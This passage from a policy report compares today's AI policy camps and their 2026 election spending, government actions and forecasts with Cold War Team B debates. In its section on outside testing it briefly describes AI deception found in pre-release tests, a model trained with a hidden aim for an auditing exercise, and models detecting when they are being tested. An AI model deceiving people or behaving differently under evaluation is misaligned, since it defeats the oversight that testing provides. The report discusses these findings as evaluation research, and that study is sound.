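Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". His examples are deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a campaign against technology that he thinks has lasted sixty years. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, had already named the movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

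About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. A year's delay therefore prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. So an accelerationist who opposes delay in order to save lives has to believe either that the chance of extinction is close to zero or that waiting would not reduce it.

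Andreessen takes the first position in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that a machine has no wants of its own. His critics answer that a system can do great harm in pursuit of a goal without wanting anything in the human sense. The second position borrows the security network's argument that an American pause might only let China catch up. Andreessen uses that argument too, and ends the essay by proposing Ronald Reagan's "We win, they lose" as a policy towards China.

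The accelerationists' other argument is that regulation would benefit large AI companies. Andreessen compares the politics of AI to Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned for a ban on alcohol and bootleggers got rich from it. He casts the researchers who fear AI as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers, who would like rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A company with billions in revenue can easily absorb a compliance cost of $10 million a year, which would put a company with twenty employees out of business.

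Trump brought this view into the White House when he chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". That October, after an Anthropic co-founder published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

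The charge is partly plausible, because Anthropic supports regulation and its safety reputation is worth money. But the laws it has supported fit the charge poorly. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so almost every start-up is exempt from them. The accelerationists have a stronger case against fifty different state laws, since even a small company may have to find out what each one requires.

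Congress has not accepted that case so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to discourage such laws by executive order, while his allies in the industry prepared to elect a friendlier Congress.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

They acted through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed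 by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). NOTUS reported that the group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies and a few rich individuals on both sides gave a total of over $180 million to political groups before the election. The center, which wants limits on such spending, regards the two networks as parts of one industry that is drowning out everyone else.

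In March the three Republicans whom Leading the Future had backed in Texas and North Carolina won their primaries, and its spokesman called them "champions for innovation". Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) put the group's planned spending at $125 million. Brown (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency companies lost often in the Illinois primaries two weeks later. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, though a group that picks likely winners can build such a record without changing any result.

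| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, together with a pro-data-centre group | None reported | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | None reported | Flint conceded |
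| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

The most expensive fight was over Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. The sums in the table come from Sataua. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. By either count, the safety side probably spent more than its opponents and still lost. Leading the Future defeated Bores, whose law it disliked, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign that the result would deter other candidates from taking up the issue.

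Spending slowed after that primary. A week before the November election, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million in the bank. Stan reports that it finished the cycle with just over $20 million. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on congressional races, so Leading the Future must have spent far less on them than its planned $125 million. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

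Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, used the spending against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

These results are poor evidence that voters share the safety network's fears. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the Democrats won control of Congress. Many of the Republicans who lost with AI money would have lost anyway, and some of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million and that most of what they put into close races went to losers, but about $170 million of the total was for cryptocurrency. The votes on data centres are the clearest result, but a person can vote against a data centre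 because of the electricity bill without having any opinion about superintelligence.

### Scholars who reject the forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the most careful critics of the safety network, and they belong to neither of its rival networks. They published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread about as slowly.

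Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the steps between a laboratory result and a changed economy. Researchers find a method, companies build products from it, and then people and institutions reorganise their work around the products. With electric power, the last step took factories about forty years, because owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption further wherever mistakes could do serious harm. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed most cases once doctors used it on real patients. They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically leads to greater power, because people can decide what a system has access to.

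They argue that societies therefore have time to adapt and should prepare to withstand many kinds of misuse and accident. Like Andreessen, they oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few trusted hands, which they think would fail and would concentrate power in the meantime. But they also want more transparency from companies and better protection for people who report problems. They do not think a few months' lead in model quality will decide the contest with China.

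AI has become more capable since then at a pace that surprised most forecasters. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a famous geometry conjecture that had stood for 80 years. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that they were writing about how soon such abilities change the world, and a proof changes very little outside mathematics. Hacking is a harder case for them, because someone who gets hold of a model that can break into computers does not need to redesign a factory to use it. They answer that defenders can use the same models to find and repair the weaknesses first, but this works only if defenders get the models early enough.

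Another group of academics, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. They dislike the safety network's forecasts about as much as Sacks does, but want far more regulation than he would accept.

### Alliances that shifted in 2026

The first open break between the government and an AI company came when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Anthropic had called for tougher chip controls against China, but on 27 February Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it from government contracts. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI offered their own models instead.

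In April Anthropic held back a new model, Mythos, from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it first to companies that could prepare defences. This strengthened the position of officials who wanted some control over such systems. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration, in which one side feared AI-assisted cyberattacks.

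Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump had reportedly heard from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and from other technology leaders. The order he signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The accelerationists could not stop this review, but they shortened it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

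The order is voluntary and rules out mandatory licences, but the administration had considerable power without them. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, and argues that the restriction was hard to maintain while similar models remained available elsewhere.

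This was the most drastic action any American government had taken against an AI model, and officials justified it on national security grounds without adopting the safety network's forecasts. People who wanted regulation had reason to dislike it too. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had already objected that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rule-making. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the White House faced growing criticism for seeking limits on OpenAI's models as well. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system, whose rules the government had still not published. Companies cannot easily challenge unpublished rules, and outsiders cannot tell whether those rules make anyone safer.

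The companies themselves were divided. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the government to help build the tools it would need to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. OpenAI's two most senior technical figures thus publicly took different positions, since Pachocki signed the request while the company's president was paying for a campaign against most regulation.

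The talks between Washington and Beijing tested the security network's premise that China would not accept limits. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said that AI must stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. The meetings show that both leaders find it useful to talk about limits, but neither has yet given anything up.

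An unlikely alliance formed on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The signers include Soares, Elmore and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; Verdon, the founder of e/acc; Joe Allen, who has covered AI for Bannon's programme; and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has spent years attacking effective altruism. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

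They could sign the same text partly because its complaints appeal to different readers. The safety network is the source of the charge that Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges. The charge that it "lobbied for self-serving regulation" is close to what Sacks said in 2025. But Constantin reports that when the Center for AI Safety explained its own position, it accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. An accelerationist can therefore read the lobbying charge as a protest against too much regulation, while a safety researcher can read it as a protest against too little. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

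The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but it did not deter investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The signers disagree about what should happen next. Soares and Tegmark want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, while Verdon wants more people to be free to join it.

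## How far the Cold War comparison fits AI

Writers on AI often look back to the nuclear age, though usually to episodes other than Team B. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* comes closest to the Team B comparison. It describes two races that Americans ran largely alone. The scientists of the Manhattan Project thought they were racing Hitler, who had decided against a bomb programme in June 1942, and analysts at RAND in the late 1950s thought they had to close a missile gap that did not exist. Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will make the same mistake, deciding that China is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that America must rush to build it first. The AI-risk community reminds him of RAND, where the young analyst Daniel Ellsberg and a colleague declined a generous pension plan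 because they did not expect to live to collect it.

*Do We Have an AI Gap?*, an article on a technology news site, also likens talk of Chinese AI to the missile gap. Williams (2025) compares the US-Chinese technology contest with the US-Soviet one because two powers dominate each, but thinks the similarity goes little further. A search found no published work comparing Team B or the 1976 Committee with the AI debate, so the three comparisons below are this report's own. Each treats a different group as the dissenters.

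| | Team B and the Committee | Accelerationists | AI safety network | China-focused network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret evidence | The US government, which showed it to Team B | AI companies, some of whose leaders belong to the network | AI companies, where some members work | Chinese companies and officials; US intelligence sees part of it |
| Who sponsors the dissent | A presidential board; private donors for the Committee | Venture capitalists and AI executives | Wealthy donors and Anthropic | Congress, Eric Schmidt and AI companies |
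| What the dispute is about | Mainly Soviet intentions | Whether very capable AI would be hard to control | Whether very capable AI would be hard to control | China's intentions and how far behind it is |
| What would count against the dissenters | Soviet restraint from a position of strength | A disaster, or models that resist control | Years of very capable AI without either | Evidence that China is not racing |

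### Safety researchers as arms controllers

The safety network has much in common with the arms-control community. Its members are recognised experts with a causal theory and a policy project. Part of the theory, which is close to Thomas Schelling's, is that developers who race each other take risks none wants, so even bitter rivals could gain from limits they can verify.

In *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, Wright (2026) complains that hardly anyone in today's security establishment thinks this way. He says Nixon signed the ABM Treaty because leaving both countries exposed to missile attack would keep both safer, but Nixon had several other motives too. Wright then describes a podcast about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is alarmingly good at hacking. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had run cyber policy at the Pentagon, discussed it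 without mentioning a treaty or any other international agreement. Buchanan said Mythos had reaffirmed his belief that an American lead is important.

The arms controllers of the 1960s had advised presidents for a decade before they got a treaty. The safety network had a foothold in government for about 15 months, from Biden's order of October 2023 until Trump revoked it. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI five months after Wright wrote, but neither has yet accepted a limit. Wright also admits that the old theory would not transfer easily. A country that fires a missile can expect retaliation because everyone can see where the missile came from, but it is often unclear who launched a cyberattack.

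The accelerationists are a poor match for Team B. Pipes and his colleagues said officials had underrated a danger, whereas accelerationists think experts exaggerate one. No official body gave the accelerationists secret evidence to review, and their ally David Sacks worked in the White House. More fundamentally, accelerationists and safety researchers disagree about whether the technology itself is dangerous, while everyone in the 1976 debate agreed that nuclear weapons could destroy the country and argued about the people who controlled them.

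### Safety researchers as Team B

Some of the safety network's arguments resemble those in Team B's report. In both, outsiders tell officials that they are complacent and argue from the worst that could happen. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, criticises the 2023 statement on extinction for comparing AI to nuclear war. It warns that the comparison could revive the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments.

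Team B had to decide whether a good case could be made for a greater threat. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe is the same kind of question, and even opponents in the AI debate answer yes. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, debated Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in late 2025. In the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball accepts that physics does not rule out AI systems that endanger people, but he thinks they are less likely than Tegmark does. A list of ways things could go wrong cannot settle how likely such systems are.

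The resemblance is weaker for remedies, because Team B's supporters responded to its worst case by asking for more weapons, while the safety network responds to its own by asking for fewer risky systems. Tegmark could still give Caspar Weinberger's reply about Soviet threats, that he could not risk being wrong. The reply has the same fault in both cases, because precautions have drawbacks and dangers of their own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to behave like earlier technologies. Ball particularly fears that a ban would allow only one licensed group, perhaps a cartel of governments, to do the research.

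The network is also less of an outsider than Team B was. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, so some of the people warning about AI hold the evidence themselves, whereas Pipes was not part of the Soviet leadership whose intentions Team B assessed.

### The China-focused network as the Committee

The China-focused network openly draws on Cold War strategy. Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project says in the preface to its strategy that NSC-68, Nitze's 1950 paper, inspired the document's purpose, clarity and structure. In June, the Vandenberg Coalition (2026), a conservative foreign policy group, also drew lessons from NSC-68, including that budgets should match a strategy's rhetoric.

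The two camps also argue alike, saying that a hostile government wants to dominate and is gaining, so Americans must spend more and trust agreements less. Kuntz (2024), in *Who’s Afraid of the PRC?*, observes that policymakers admit AI has risks but nearly always treat losing to China as the greater one, and that they seldom explain in detail what they fear China would do with the technology. Nitze, by contrast, wrote out his scenario step by step, so that others could attack each step.

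Experts also disagree about China's intentions, as they did about the Soviet Union's. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, a witness from the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a US commission that Chinese leaders see AI as the foundation of future economic and military power, and began with a plan their government published in 2017. *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a 2026 podcast episode, argues instead that China cares most about practical uses, such as making up for a shortage of workers. Both could be true, because a government can want useful AI in its factories and strong AI in its army without trying to build superintelligence, just as Soviet leaders could plan to fight a war they hoped to avoid.

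On capability, however, the network wants America to keep a lead, whereas Nitze and Rostow said that America was falling behind and wanted it to recover one. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities", because it lacks capital, talent and advanced chips. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report, calls Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" and counts at least seven developers with formidable systems.

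The network's relations with the government differ even more from the Committee's. The Committee spent four years attacking a president's policy, whereas the White House adopted the language of a race in its own Action Plan. The China-focused network is therefore closer to James Conant's committee of 1950, which campaigned for a build-up that Truman already wanted. The network has also had commercial allies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration, telling the president that America must win the "AI War". Wang had a commercial interest, since his company sold data to AI developers. But in March he co-wrote a paper with Schmidt that advised against a Manhattan Project for AI, so that interest does not explain everything he said.

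An independent check on the race would be very valuable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that American intelligence track how much grid power Chinese data centres use, along with smuggled chips and the most important researchers. It notes that the Chinese progress people called a "Sputnik moment" was roughly in line with existing trends. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* gives a less hopeful view of how much one country can learn about another's progress. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs in 1970, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what its owners are training.

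### What the forecasts got right

Forecasts about AI are easier to check than Team B's claims about the Soviet Union because forecasters gave numbers and dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

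The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. The institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, the independent testing group METR published a result close to the panel's forecast.

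| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software task | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
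| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |

In *AI 2027*, the source of the last forecast, members of the safety network describe a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised that estimate to 75 per cent. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because most others underestimated progress by a larger margin. The scenario's makers erred towards alarm, as Team B did, but they published an assessment of their own errors within a year, which Team B never did for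 its forecast of 500 Backfire bombers.

In July 2025, Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, called his forecast "pure fantasy". The accelerationists' charge that talk of powerful AI is hype has therefore held up poorly, and members of both rival networks have made good forecasts.

The nuclear estimates are a reason for some caution about AI forecasts. Analysts who had expected too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s were forecasting too many warheads by 1974. Todd says he underestimated AI partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last. Forecasters who now project the faster trend could overestimate progress if it slows. The institute's panel had not projected that trend. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would match top professionals in all desk work before 2100 and,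 if that happened, expected it around 2050.

### Why good forecasts leave the main dispute open

A forecast of catastrophe combines a judgment of how likely very capable AI is with a judgment of how likely disaster is once it exists. Two people might each think there is a 50 per cent chance of such AI by 2030, while one puts the chance that it then leads to disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 0.02 per cent. Their overall forecasts would be 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent. If new results persuade both that the AI is 90 per cent likely, their forecasts rise to 18 per cent and 0.018 per cent, which are still a thousandfold apart.

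Ball and Tegmark differ in much this way. In their debate, Ball guessed that by about 2030 an AI system would have largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and outdone any lawyer. He still put the chance of doom at 0.01 per cent, but later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. The proofs of 2026 support his view of capability but are almost no evidence about which man is right about danger.

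Similarly, the Air Force was right in the mid-1960s that Moscow would build many more missiles, but no one could tell from the buildup whether Soviet leaders wanted a war or only planned for one, a distinction Richard Betts made.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a reason to expect the gap to persist. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they choose narrow ones, such as scores on examinations, which reveal little about how AI will affect the world. Todd's scoring of past forecasts partly supports this. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, although AI achieved the test results years earlier than they predicted.

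The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the group behind *AI 2027*, says a calm economy should reassure no one. It argues that danger requires only that AI companies, governments and armies adopt the technology quickly, and the companies already use their own models to do AI research. If that research speeds up further research, the most important changes will happen inside a few laboratories before they appear in any economic statistic. The argument is coherent, but it leaves the public with little to watch, because the best available test is what happens inside the laboratories, and the companies control that.

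Capability forecasts still matter. A person who dismissed catastrophe because the necessary AI was decades away can no longer rely on that reason. A forecaster who has repeatedly been right about progress also deserves to be heard on danger, although nobody has a track record on that question.

### Companies as witnesses

In 1976 the government held the photographs and intercepts, and it did not sell the weapons it was assessing. Today private companies own most of the evidence about advanced AI, and they also sell the technology and take part in the policy debate. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified about China to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), described Anthropic as the world's fourth most valuable private company. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published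 in the newsletter ChinAI, disputes the company's view of that competition, arguing that what counts is how widely a country uses a technology. Outsiders can make that argument from public figures, but they can't use such figures to argue about what Anthropic's unreleased models can do.

Even specialists have to guess at basic facts. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario, they could not establish whether any company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, a model then a year old. They thought none had, but they were very uncertain. PFIAB could ask the president to open the files to the critics it chose, but no standing body has that power over AI companies.

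Researchers can also put an AI model through a thousand imaginary crises, count how often it attacks, then change one detail and run the test again. Pipes and other Cold War analysts could not test the Politburo this way. Many Chinese developers even publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so Americans can download and examine a rival's system, as they could not with a Soviet SS-18 missile. But a published model may not be its maker's best. Carlos Perez, a security researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, warns that China also runs unreleased models, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one.

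### Outside tests as a second team

Companies, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research test models before or soon after release. One common method is red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the name to Cold War exercises in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Nitze's "Red Team" of 1969 belonged to the same tradition.

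At their best, outside tests are better competitive analysis than Team B was. METR's tasks have definite answers, so a company that disagrees can repeat the measurement. Testers can also dissent in public. In May 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because that version deceived people too readily in tests. Anthropic printed the advice in its report on the finished model, which it said had improved. Readers could see both sides in one document, which Ford's officials never arranged for Team B.

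Outside testing of AI is weaker on time and access. The US government may get 30 days with a new model, far less than the twelve weeks that Team B found too short, although a computer can run many thousands of tests in a month. Access matters more. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. Companies decide how much access most outside testers get, and a tester who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to soften criticism of it.

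Clean test results also leave room for rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in every 333 tries, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 1,000 tests will all come back clean. So 1,000 clean tests show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, which allows for up to 3,000 failures in a million conversations. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, but models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

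A tester who treats misbehaviour as proof of danger, and good behaviour as proof that the model is hiding something, repeats Team B's mistake about Soviet submarine detectors. Researchers can do better by planting a fault, as in the experiment with the hidden aim, and seeing how often testers find it. They can then estimate how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Nobody in 1976 could plant a Soviet detector to test American intelligence this way.

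Testers can be one-sided too. Someone who looks only for ways a model might help a terrorist will usually find a few. A fairer test compares people who have the model with people who have only a search engine, so it can show either that the model helps or that it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such studies, with professionals in realistic conditions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI in military systems should meet the risk thresholds that already apply to other safety-critical equipment. If everyone agrees on the threshold before testing, a developer cannot lower it after seeing the results.

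In his debate with Tegmark, Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check an aircraft's parts against known standards, down to the metal in a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. Tegmark answered that companies should still have to show independent experts how often their product fails. AI developers cannot yet do this for the failures that worry Tegmark most, because nobody has a settled list of parts to check. Ball's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that someone must build at least large parts of a superintelligent system to find out whether it is safe. Testing therefore cannot replace a decision about whether to build it.

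Testing a model cannot show what its owner will do. Ball suspects that none of the leading American companies would release a model that threatened to overthrow the government. Anthropic held Mythos back in April 2026, which gives him some support, but one company's choice is weak evidence of what the others would do if a rival were close behind.
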